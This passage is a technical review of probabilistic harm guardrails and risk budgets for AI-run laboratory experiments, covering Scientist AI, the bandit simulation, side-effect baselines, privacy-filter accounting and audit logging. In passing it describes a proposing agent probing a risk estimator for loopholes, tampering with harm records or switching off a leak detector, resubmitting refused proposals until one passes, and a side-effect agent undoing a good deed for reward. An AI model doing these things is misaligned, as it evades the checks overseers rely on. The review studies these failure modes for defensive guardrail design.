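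Each entry in the history can move the averaged estimate a little, but it changes the cautious estimate only by removing or restoring a theory, or by changing what a surviving theory predicts. The most useful entry is often the result of a safe test for which the dangerous theory and its rivals predict different outcomes.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated gambling task, called a bandit, that is small enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among ten actions, each with a known list of ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a theory that starts out as likely as any other. An action's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each reward also includes random noise. The agent favours actions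 with a high expected reward, but if any single reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. They wanted a case in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

An episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, the guardrail removes every action whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a rejection threshold. If no action is left, the episode ends. The authors ran 10,000 episodes for several thresholds and compared four guardrails.

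| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Deaths and reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | The average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones many deaths, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | That of the theory with the largest product | Few deaths, little reward |
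| Proposition 4.5 | The highest among credible theories | Depends on the credibility cutoff |

With a cutoff close to 1, the credible set shrinks to the leading theory or little more. The guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. Taking more risks earned the agent more reward up to a point, but at a rejection threshold of 0.1 it began to die so early that it lost reward too. With a cutoff close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At cutoffs in between, the guardrail performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse.

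So the simulation does not show that the cautious rule beats plain averaging. The setup favored averaging, which works best when the prior is exactly right, because the program drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the guardrails used as their prior. The case for caution is that a real prior will be wrong in unknown ways, and the simulation did not include such a prior.

A separate test measured how often the highest credible estimate was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, even at large cutoffs. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing for cutoffs above about 0.001, and a failure probability of 5% needs a cutoff below 0.00005. But for actions with a true probability of 0.5, large cutoffs usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall result came from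 the less dangerous actions, so tests of a guardrail on real experiments should report its errors on the dangerous ones separately.

### One step at a time

The cheating guardrail is the most instructive of the four, since it knew the true theory and the agent still died often at a threshold of 0.1. The paper gives the arithmetic for the case where every action has a harm probability of 0.1. Over 25 steps, the probability of at least one explosion is

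1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Proposition 4.5 bounds the probability of harm at each step, not the total across steps. The failure probability δ covers the whole sequence, but the risk of harm that the guardrail accepts at each step accumulates. With a 1% risk per step, the probability of at least one harm over 25 independent steps is 22%, so a program of experiments also needs a limit on its total risk.

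### The true theory must be among the candidates

All these bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. An example in the paper's appendix shows what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The difference between the number of heads and tails swings arbitrarily far in both directions, so the posterior forever alternates between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other. If one of those theories predicted harm and the other did not, chance variation in the flips would keep switching the guardrail between blocking and allowing.

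When the observations are independent, a version of the convergence result holds even if the true theory is not among the candidates. The posterior then concentrates on the theories that come closest to the truth in predicting the observations. Such a theory could predict every reading in a laboratory's record almost perfectly and still be wrong about an experiment that nobody has run yet.

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also assumes that at least one candidate causal model is correct. It argues that Scientist AI can express theories in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which would include every known scientific model. That makes it more plausible that the true theory has some prior weight, but the weight could be extremely small, since the prior favours short descriptions. If the prior is 2⁻ⁿ for a theory n bits long, a 100-bit theory, about a dozen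 characters of text, has a prior of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. For δ = 0.05, the credibility cutoff then has to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

In the example of step B, such a cutoff would keep the hazard theory in the set until there were 107 clean readings instead of six. This increase is modest relative to how much smaller the cutoff is, because independent evidence shrinks a false theory's posterior exponentially. Theories that the available experiments can't test are the problem, because no cutoff low enough to keep the true theory in the set will ever remove them.

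There is also the practical problem that nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues advise setting the cutoff a few orders of magnitude below this prior and acknowledge that people will have to estimate the prior. Anyone who overestimates it will have a weaker guarantee than they think.

### Harm that the record misses

Keeping several theories has an advantage over averaging them. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in the meaning of H. In one, H is true when harm has occurred, and in the other, when harm has been recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of history can provide evidence for one over the other.

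If the recording fails, the data will follow the second theory, and the posterior of the first may drop sharply. Before that happens, a low enough cutoff very probably keeps both theories in the credible set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. In a laboratory, such an attempt might be a proposal to switch off the instrument that detects a leak. An averaged estimate would count the first theory's prediction of harm only in proportion to that theory's posterior.

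### Criticism and replies

Much of the published criticism predates the theorems. *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* is a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Bengio's February 2024 post, which proposed that an AI should reject any action that some plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. Several commenters expected this to paralyse the AI. One gave the example of a theory that predicts harm whenever humans would not understand what is happening. This theory is simple enough to have a fair amount of prior weight, and a history of well-understood experiments provides no evidence against it. A guardrail that counted it as plausible would block most original research.

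Another commenter thought it acceptable for an early system to be unable to act at times, as long as nobody puts it in charge of an emergency. The commenter saw a greater danger that programmers would make a useless system less cautious until it became useful. In terms of the theorem, they would raise the credibility cutoff past the point where the guarantee holds, and nothing in the system would show that they had.

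The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. A toy example by Cohen and colleagues gives some evidence that a very low cutoff need not prevent action when help is available. In it, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It starts with about half a million theories of how a human expert chooses, uses a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴, and asks the expert when the credible theories disagree. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. But the clients' tastes never changed, and they came back thousands of times. A laboratory trying something new has much less repetition to learn from.

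The LessWrong critics also doubted that the method would improve on an ensemble, a handful of models that developers train from different random starting points and compare. They regard an ensemble as a small sample from the posterior, and one recalled that ensembles in practice often had about four members. The worked case above suggests that four would almost never include a dangerous theory if such theories have a posterior of about 0.0005. A random sample of 2,000 theories misses a theory that improbable 37% of the time, and it takes about 6,000 to include it with 95% probability. The critics answer that at such low probabilities the guardrail would mostly pick up spurious theories of harm, like the one about human understanding. The theorems don't settle this, because they limit only underestimates.

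A more basic objection is that the paper assumes we can tell whether a given theory implies harm. The rule can't be applied without this, and it is hard to do if the theory is a large neural network that humans can't read. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a forum post about the paper he co-wrote, MacDermott (2024) agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and probably requires solving this problem. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

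Even a readable oracle would only approximate the posterior, and approximating the set of credible theories is much harder, according to Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Bengio argued that more computing power would bring such approximations closer to the true posterior without requiring unlimited data. He also noted that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An AI agent that submits hundreds of proposals and sees which ones are approved would have many chances to do so.

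In the current design of Scientist AI, described in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail uses the Predictor's averaged estimate, with safety margins for approximation error, instead of the cautious maximum. The system therefore does not have to search through thousands of unlikely theories for every proposal. The safety result is relative to the posterior, not the true probabilities, and the paper leaves open whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

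## Limits for single steps and limits for the whole program

The design of Scientist AI includes a step threshold, which limits the harm from each proposed experiment, and a program limit, which limits the harm from everything the experimenter runs. The step threshold alone is not enough because small risks accumulate, as in the exploding bandit. Bengio and colleagues define both limits in their July 2026 paper, but the guardrail they describe checks only the step threshold.

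### The rule for a single step

The paper states the rule for releasing an answer. For an experiment a, with c for the context that the scaffold supplies, it becomes

increase(a) = max(0, logit P(H | c, do(run a)) − logit P(H | c, do(refuse a))).

Here logit p is the log-odds of p, and do(…) marks an intervention. The scaffold blocks the experiment if the increase reaches the step threshold, which people should set low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

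For small probabilities, the rule depends on the ratio of the new risk to the old one. Doubling the risk adds about 0.7, whether it goes from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%. A threshold of 0.2 allows the risk to rise by about a fifth.

An experiment that lowers the risk scores zero, not a negative number. The paper also replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, because the log-odds of zero is minus infinity. The floor can hide early increases in risk. With a floor of one in a million, a step that takes the risk from one in a billion to one in ten million scores zero, although it multiplies the risk by 100.

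### What history does to the comparison

Both terms use the same context, so a dangerous history raises both. Suppose that steps A, B and C have left a dangerous product on a laboratory's shelf, and that the probability of H is 30% even if the laboratory does nothing more. Step D would make the product slightly easier to use and raise the probability to 33%. That counts as an increase of only 0.14, so a step threshold of 0.2 would allow it. The same threshold would block the first step of a new program elsewhere if it raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, even though step D adds 30,000 times as much risk.

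An absolute threshold has the opposite fault. If the guardrail refuses every experiment for which P(H | c, do(run a)) is 1% or more, it stops step D but also everything else this laboratory proposes, including calibrating a balance and destroying the dangerous product.

| Proposal | Risk if refused | Risk if run | Increase | Step threshold of 0.2 | Absolute threshold of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
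| First step of a new program | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.69 | Refuse | Allow |
| Step D | 30% | 33% | 0.14 | Allow | Refuse |
| Calibrating a balance | 30% | 30% | 0 | Allow | Refuse |
| Destroying the product | 30% | 2% | 0 | Allow | Refuse |

The log-odds scale causes part of the problem. A threshold of 1 percentage point, as in the earlier examples, would refuse step D and allow the other three. But it would also allow a step that raises the risk from one in a million to 0.9%, which is 9,000 times as high. A guardrail could require every experiment to pass both the log-odds test and the percentage-point test, and would then refuse the first step of the new program as well as step D. A program's risk could still grow slowly, because each check starts from the risk left by the earlier steps.

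### The limit for the whole program

The program limit has a fixed starting point. It compares using the guardrail with refusing every proposal from the beginning:

total increase = max(0, logit P(H | do(use the guardrail)) − logit P(H | do(refuse everything))).

Past steps now raise only the first term. If the risk would have been one in a million without steps A, B and C, the total increase is already 13.0 before anybody proposes step D.

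People have to choose the program limit, which is also relative. A limit of 2.3 lets the odds rise tenfold, which could raise a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from 5% to 34%. So it is hard to choose a sensible limit without some idea of the background risk.

The guardrail does not calculate the total increase, so a program can pass the step threshold every time and still exceed the program limit (Remark 5.28 of the paper). Even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could allow steps that together exceed that limit.

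According to the same remark, a real deployment would need a proven relation between the increases for single steps and the total. With that relation and a bounded number of steps, people could divide the program limit into fixed shares or manage it as a budget. Bengio and colleagues leave resets, online accumulation and changing thresholds to future work.

### When the increases add up

Suppose the background risk is one in a million, the step threshold is a log-odds increase of 0.25, and a program has 50 experiments that each add 0.2. Every experiment passes. If the increases add, they total 10 and raise the log-odds from −13.8 to −3.8, a risk of about 2%. The last experiment gets the same score as the first but adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk, roughly 17,000 times as much.

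The increases do add up to the total increase if the guardrail compares stopping after each experiment with stopping just before it. Let Lₖ be the log-odds of H if the laboratory runs the first k experiments and the guardrail refuses all later ones. If experiment k gets the score Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁, the intermediate terms cancel and the 50 scores sum to L₅₀ − L₀. If some experiments lower the risk and the guardrail scores them as zero, the sum overstates the total increase, which is safer than understating it.

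The published rule instead compares allowing one experiment with refusing it, leaving the rule for all other proposals unchanged, so the score depends on the Predictor's forecast of what the guardrail will do later. Suppose A and A′ are alternative routes to the same result, either one raises the probability of H to 1%, and running both adds nothing. If the Predictor predicts that the guardrail will allow A′, then refusing A makes no difference and A scores zero. A′ scores zero for the same reason. The guardrail therefore allows both, and the total increase is 9.2.

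Including the history can fix this. A guardrail with its refusal of A in the history would give A′ its full 9.2 and refuse A′ too. A Predictor that predicts the refusal of A′ would give A the full 9.2 in the first place.

If harm instead requires A, B and C together, and the Predictor forecasts that the laboratory will finish all three, refusing any one of them prevents the harm. Each step therefore gets the full score, so the three scores add up to three times the total harm.

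Adding the scores also overstates the total when the hazards are separate and the guardrail scores each proposal without the history. Suppose each of the 50 experiments has its own accident risk of 0.22 in a million. Each scores 0.2 against the background risk, so the scores add up to 10. After all 50 experiments, the actual risk, including the background, is about 12 in a million, which scores 2.5 against the same background.

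New results can make old scores wrong. Suppose step A seems to raise the risk from one in a million to 1.2 in a million, so the guardrail records an increase of 0.2. The result then shows that the product is much more dangerous than anyone thought, and the risk is now one in a thousand. (If the original estimate was well calibrated, this happens at most about once in 800 such cases.) When the laboratory proposes step B, both risks being compared already reflect that result, so the guardrail never records the jump, and its record still shows 0.2 when the total increase is 6.9.

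The scaffold would therefore have to rescore past steps whenever important results arrive. It would query the Predictor for the current risk and for what the risk would have been if the laboratory had never started. The second query is harder than the one in the step rule because it supposes a change to the past, not just to the future.

Small errors accumulate too. If the Predictor underestimates every increase by 0.05, then after 50 steps the record is 2.5 too low, and the actual odds of harm are 12 times the odds it implies. Random errors in both directions would mostly cancel, but a hazard that the Predictor models incorrectly will probably bias many estimates in the same direction.

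### Choosing the baseline

Research on side effects has examined a similar choice of what to compare against. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to stop an AI agent from causing needless disruption during a task, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. They reduced the agent's reward by a penalty that grew with the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

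The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of difference, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and changed the world irreversibly. A guardrail that compared today's risk with the risk on the day a program began would have a related problem. If another laboratory published a finding that doubled everyone's risk, the guardrail would count 0.7 against the laboratory running the program.

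The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. It is similar to the option of refusing everything in the program limit. This baseline doesn't penalize the agent for other people's actions, but it can reward the agent for undoing a good deed. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

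The program limit allows something similar. Suppose an old store of material carries a 5% risk if nobody acts, and a laboratory makes it safe, reducing the risk to 1%. With a program limit of 0.5, measured against refusing everything, the laboratory may then run experiments that raise the risk to 8%. Under a budget that gives no credit for reductions, it could raise the risk only to 1.6%.

The stepwise baseline, which corresponds to the step threshold, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But the penalty can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated both worlds forward with no further actions and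 compared the two futures. With this change and a measure that reflected the size of the effect, the agent avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds. A guardrail already makes a forward-looking comparison if H covers a long enough period. If H covered only harm on the day of the experiment, the guardrail would miss harm from a product that stays on the shelf until someone uses it.

The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Step D would also escape a penalty, because the risk is already 30% without it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one for every task.

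For the laboratory, the default could be to make the product safe and stop. Step D would then compare 33% with 2%, an increase of 3.2 in log-odds, and the guardrail would block it. The guardrail would also block calibrating the balance until the laboratory had made the product safe. This brings back much of the bluntness of an absolute threshold, though some people might consider the demand reasonable.

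### Budgets for steps chosen along the way

A laboratory decides what to do next after seeing its latest result, so a budget has to work even when nobody knows the steps in advance. Privacy research has dealt with a very similar problem. Differential privacy adds random noise to answers about a dataset to limit what anyone can learn about one person in it. The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under one version of the person's record to its probability under another. By Bayes' rule, this is how far the answer moves an observer's log-odds between the two versions. Each query has a parameter ε that caps its loss.

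Earlier theorems on the total loss let an analyst choose each query after seeing previous answers, but required the number of queries and their values of ε in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, removed this requirement. They defined two tools:

- A privacy filter stops the analysis before the loss exceeds a preset budget.
- A privacy odometer has no preset budget and reports a running upper bound on the loss so far.

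They proved that adding up the values of ε works for both, even if the analyst chooses every value along the way. This works because the total loss is exactly the sum of the losses at each step, given everything before that step.

A tighter formula is available when people fix the values in advance. If we allow a failure probability δ, the total is at most

√(2 ln(1/δ) Σε²) + Σ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

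For 50 queries with ε = 0.2 and δ = 1%, this gives 5.3, compared with 10 for the simple sum. The result is lower because some answers mislead the observer because of the noise and partly cancel the others.

Rogers and colleagues showed that this formula can fail when the analyst makes choices along the way. In their proof, the analyst watches the running loss and stops when it is unusually high. A filter can still achieve about the same rate because its budget is fixed, but an odometer's bound has to be somewhat looser. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues then built filters that essentially match the formula, including its constants (*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, 2022). An analyst who discovers that one more query would be enough can use the rest of the budget on it.

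More detailed accounting doesn't always preserve this freedom. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied filters that track the whole distribution of each query's loss instead of a single number. They proved that an analyst who adapts queries to earlier results can exceed some budgets unless, for any two combinations of allowed queries, one is at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Most realistic sets of queries fail this condition. For the most widely used kind of budget, the excess is a fairly small factor that grows only polylogarithmically.

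The simple sum is the safest choice for a guardrail. The tighter formula gives a lower total because it relies on random losses cancelling out, whereas a laboratory accumulates materials and know-how with each step it completes. In privacy research, each ε is also a proven maximum regardless of what came before, while the increase for an experiment is an estimate that can change completely with the history. In the example where only the combination of A, B and C is dangerous, adding up scores for the three proposals, each judged alone, would not reveal the 50% risk from step C.

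### Enforcing a program limit

In a hypothetical example, two five-step programs each have a program limit of 2, and the increases add. The uneven program has increases of 0.1, 0.1, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. The steady program has five increases of 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

| Method | Uneven program | Steady program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares of 0.4 | Refuses the third step | Refuses every step |
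| Running budget of 2 | Allows all five steps | Allows four steps, refuses the fifth |
| Running budget, reset after the third step | Allows all five steps | Allows all five steps |
| Look-ahead over the whole program | Allows all five steps | Refuses at the start |

Equal shares need no record of past increases, but people have to know the maximum number of steps in advance. The shares can also become too small to be useful. A laboratory that runs 500 experiments would get a share of 0.004 for each, which is probably less than the error in the estimates.

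A running budget lets a program use more of its allowance where it needs to. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that use software tools. Each action uses up part of a shared budget. The amount depends partly on fixed rules and partly on a language model's judgement of the action in context. Before a new action, the system samples several possible outcomes and checks whether the amount they would use fits into what remains.

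Pan's system gives extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of using the average cost. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of costing nothing and a 5% chance of costing 1. The average cost is 0.05, but the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0.5. With 0.3 left in the budget, the action would pass a check on the average but fail a check on the worst tenth.

With an agent built on the model Llama3-70B, one type of attack succeeded 88% of the time without a defence and 44% of the time with the full system. But Pan and colleagues measure costs on their own scale, so their budget cannot be converted into a limit on the probability of harm.

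A running budget also needs a step threshold, or an experimenter could use up the whole budget on a single experiment. The order of the steps matters too, because a laboratory that has used up its budget can't run an experiment with an increase of 0.01, even if the same experiment would have passed easily a year earlier. Any active laboratory whose experiments carry small but real risks will eventually use up its budget.

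Resets solve that problem by restoring the budget at intervals, but they allow an experimenter to spread a program over several periods. With a limit of 2 per quarter, an experimenter can reach a total of 10 in five quarters, which raises a risk of one in a million to about 2%. A reset makes sense if the earlier risk is gone, for example because the laboratory has destroyed the product. The passage of time is poor evidence of this, so it would be better to restore the budget when records show that the hazard no longer exists, although the laboratory would still keep what it has learned.

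Some monitors reset gradually. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for software agents that calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the series. It smooths the second score with a moving average in which old evidence fades. If each step keeps 90% of the previous average, a score from 20 steps ago has 12% of the weight of the current one. The system also carries forward a compact summary of the whole series, which might preserve some of what the average loses. Fading may suit a software agent whose recent actions matter most, but a stored laboratory product doesn't become less dangerous because the laboratory has since run 20 routine experiments.

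The same system offers one way to anticipate hazards. Lin and colleagues trained it on recorded series of actions. The target was 1 for a hazardous action and the action just before it, and lower for earlier actions, down to zero beyond a set distance. The system therefore learns to recognize the actions that lead up to a hazard without listing every possible continuation. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long series. It blocks an action when the immediate danger is high and holds it when the combined score is high, with both thresholds calibrated on safe series. This calibration controls false alarms but does not set how much total harm is tolerated.

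A guardrail could also look ahead by calculation. Regehr and colleagues express the worst case under a privacy filter as a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position by the values of the positions that can follow it. For experiments with additive increases, the equivalent is

W(state) = max over allowed steps a of [increase(a) + W(state after a)],

where W is the largest further increase that the guardrail's rule would permit, and is zero if the rule permits no more steps. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical. With ten possible experiments at each point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, before counting the different results each experiment could have. A guardrail would have to concentrate on the likely ones.

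If the increases are additive and refusing a step is always safe, a running budget already keeps the worst case within the limit, so looking ahead helps little. Looking ahead is more useful when stopping halfway is dangerous. The steady program in the table completes four steps before the budget runs out, and stopping there might leave an unstable intermediate product. A guardrail that estimates the harm of the whole program at the start could request a redesign before the first step.

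Looking ahead also matters when the guardrail might fail to stop a later step. Suppose a laboratory that completes step B has a 20% chance of attempting step C, which would lead to H half the time if not stopped. If the guardrail stops 95% of such attempts, step B adds a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If the laboratory could run step C somewhere the guardrail does not cover, step B adds a 10% risk. The right score for an early step therefore depends partly on how reliably the guardrail will stop later ones.

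## What must be recorded about past experiments

The scores and budgets described so far all depend on what the laboratory recorded. A field in the record is worth keeping if removing it would make the guardrail worse at estimating the laboratory's state, its purpose or which theory is true.

### What each field contributes

The state depends mostly on materials. In the earlier calculation for step C, with a 61% probability of a harmful purpose, the estimated harm was 32% if the product of A and B was almost certainly still there and 0.7% if the laboratory had almost certainly thrown it away. A guardrail can't choose between these figures unless the record shows how much of each material the laboratory made, used and destroyed, and where the rest is. The record should also show what each material came from. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends giving every sample a stable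 identifier and linking it to its parent samples. By the paper's test, a record is good if a reader can follow one specimen through every operation.

The record must also include the protocol as the laboratory ran it, because the proposal shows only what the guardrail approved. The worrying reading from step A raised the estimated harm of step B only because it was more likely under the hazard theory than under the ordinary one. If the laboratory had changed the conditions so that the reading had a 50% chance under both theories, it would be no evidence for either, and the estimated harm should stay at 0.7%. Such changes can be accidental. In an automated laboratory, a device can time out or move imprecisely after the software has acknowledged the command, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also calls for evidence that each operation physically finished.

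The record should include raw results because a summary reflects whatever theory its writer had in mind. "Step A worked" could be true whether or not the reading was worrying. If somebody thinks of the hazard theory a year later, the scaffold will need the original reading to rescore the earlier steps, so the raw files should be kept even if they are too large to send with every query.

Leaving out failed and abandoned runs can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a laboratory runs step A three times, gets two worrying readings and one clean one, and records only the clean one. If the readings are independent, the full record multiplies the odds of the hazard theory by 10 × 10 × 0.53 ≈ 53. This raises the theory's probability from 2% to 52% and the estimated harm of step B to 16%. The clean reading alone lowers the probability to 1.1% and the estimated harm to 0.4%. If the context also stated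 that this laboratory tries up to three times and records only a clean reading, the probability would be 1.8%, which is a fair estimate from such a record but far below the 52% from the full record.

The stated purpose is weak evidence of the real purpose, because someone with a harmful purpose would probably state a harmless one. The stated purpose is more useful for calculating likelihood ratios, because without it the guardrail has no specific legitimate program to compare with the harmful one.

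The record should include every refused proposal, the experimenter's later versions of it, and the score of each. Many resubmissions are honest redesigns that remove the hazard, but a reader can confirm this only by comparing the versions. Repeated attempts also make an approval less reassuring. If each version of a dangerous proposal independently has a 5% chance of passing through random error, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the record contained only the approved version, that version would look like a first attempt.

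Each entry needs to state when the event happened and when somebody recorded it. Running a step after a worrying reading suggests something different about the experimenter's purpose than running it before, and an account written three weeks later is less reliable than one written the same afternoon. Computer logs can still show events in the wrong order, because the clocks of different devices drift apart and messages can arrive out of sequence.

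The last field is who or what chose the next step. Six experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, together raised the probability of a harmful purpose from 0.01% to 61%. If an optimisation program chose four of them by a rule that would have been the same for any purpose, only the other two count as evidence and the probability is 0.25%. The record should also include who set the program's objective, since that was a human choice.

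### Observations and claims

The scaffold has to turn a laboratory's log into statements for the Predictor's context. LawZero divides training data into factual observations (such as instrument readings) and communication acts (claims), and this division also suits the log. Bengio and colleagues require each communication act to include the claim's source, where it appeared and the time.

The entry "The experimenter reported no growth" therefore records what the experimenter reported, which is only evidence about whether growth occurred. Suppose that growth has a prior probability of 30%, and that the experimenter reports no growth in 95% of the cases where there is none. If the experimenter misses growth in 5% of the cases where it occurs, the report lowers its probability to 2.2%. If the experimenter misses it in 40% of those cases, the probability is still 15%. A scaffold that recorded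 "no growth" as a fact would set the probability to zero in both cases. Past runs with both a report and an instrument reading on record can help estimate the experimenter's reliability.

Scientist AI is designed to make this inference through the Explainer. When a source claims something, one of the Explainer's possible explanations must be that the claim is true. Others might be that the experimenter looked at the wrong vessel or wanted approval for the next step.

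Instruments can be inaccurate too, but they can't be insincere. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) recounts the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whose sincerity and accuracy we can both doubt, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer.

Here is a sample record of one run of step B in both forms:

| Field | Factual observation | Communication act |
| --- | --- | --- |
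| Purpose | None | 1 March 2026, proposal 14: the experimenter stated that step B would test the stability of the product of step A |
| Protocol as run | 3 March, 09:10 to 09:40: flow sensor 2 registered 12 transfers | 3 March, 16:30, notebook: the experimenter wrote that the run followed the protocol |
| Result | 3 March, 14:05: reader 1 returned 0.04 for vessel 7 | 3 March, 16:30, notebook: the experimenter wrote that vessel 7 showed no growth |
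| Leftover product | 3 March, 14:20: balance 3 returned 4.0 g for container 22 | 3 March, 16:30, notebook: the experimenter wrote that container 22 held about 4 g of product |

The record needs both the experimenter's claims and the instrument observations, because no instrument measures purpose, and a balance can weigh a container's contents but can't identify them. A claim can also repeat an observation. If the experimenter copied "about 4 g" from the balance, the notebook entry adds almost no evidence about the weight.

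A software message needs the same care as a notebook entry. If a robot's controller returns "done", the observed fact is that the program returned this word, and whether the liquid moved is still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues accept that records will sometimes be sorted incorrectly. For safety-critical uses, they recommend checking data quality and expressing more uncertainty or abstaining.

### What laboratories record now

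Electronic laboratory notebooks, where researchers write up their plans, methods and results, are the most likely place to find a stated purpose or a reason for the next step. But most of what they contain is what researchers choose to report, so researchers can leave out a failed run or leftover material.

Regulated laboratories also keep audit trails. In the United States, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, 21 CFR Part 11) requires computer-generated, time-stamped trails of the entries and actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes must not obscure earlier information. If somebody changes a leftover from 4 g to zero, the trail must still show the 4 g, but it won't show a leftover that nobody entered.

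Europe is revising its rules for drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) covers documentation, computer systems and a new annex on AI. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafters had sorted around 2,900 comments on the computer-systems annex but had not yet reviewed them in detail. Such rules do not cover most exploratory research.

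The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standards provide a common vocabulary for recording where things came from. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PROV links entities, activities and agents. For example, the product of step A is an entity, step B is an activity that used it, and the laboratory is the agent responsible. A companion standard constrains the order of events, so software can detect a record in which step B used the product before step A made it. But PROV doesn't oblige anyone to keep records, and a valid PROV file can omit every failed run.

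Zhang and colleagues propose a fuller log for self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots run them. Each proposal, safety decision, command and device response gets its own entry, so a reader can tell whether a proposal was blocked or a device failed. Much of this, including the export to the PROV provenance standard, is still a design. Records of this kind already exist in machine learning, where experiments leave no materials behind. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) comes with public logs that give a rationale for each proposed trial and show whether the system kept the trial, discarded it or found it invalid.

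For materials, Google's VERID system comes closer to what a guardrail needs. Conventional automation logs only whether a script completed, according to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026). VERID keeps a digital model of the contents and volume of every container, saves it before, during and after each block of commands, and stores video alongside a line-by-line log.

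In one test with dyes, each transfer in a dilution series carried forward 68–70% of the dye instead of the intended half. The scripts had completed normally, and a human operator found the causes by comparing the video with the log. In another test, dye left on the inside of the pipette tips added about 41% to a transfer. VERID calculates its stored volumes from a model, so effects missing from the model, like this one, can make its figure for the amount left over wrong. Tracking the ancestry of each mixture is a planned extension.

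Other self-driving laboratories record less. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent exported a log of nine runs at its operator's request. The agent said the log contained each run's status and parameters, plus its result and a "green score" where available. The agent did not mention leftover material or the reason for each run.

Missing fields are hard to fill in years later, as *Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) found with 118,298 records from a microscopy archive covering 2023 to 2026. Only about 20% of the records could be matched to a specific material. About half of the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., which suggests a lot of unattended work, but the files did not show whether a person, a script or an AI agent was in control. The archive also lacked records of failed operations and of the reasons for decisions. Inferring changes of the microscope's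 probe from jumps in its calibration gave 360 separate periods with one cutoff and 489 with a looser one.

Kalinin and colleagues restricted their study to the instrument's files partly because detailed sample histories often stay with the users of a shared facility. A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote clients, could easily have the same problem. The operator would have the instrument logs, while the client would know the experiment's purpose and perhaps the samples' history. Kalinin and colleagues propose keeping linked histories of the sample, the instrument and the decisions. These would cover most of what a guardrail needs if the decision history included refusals.

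### What a tamper-evident log proves

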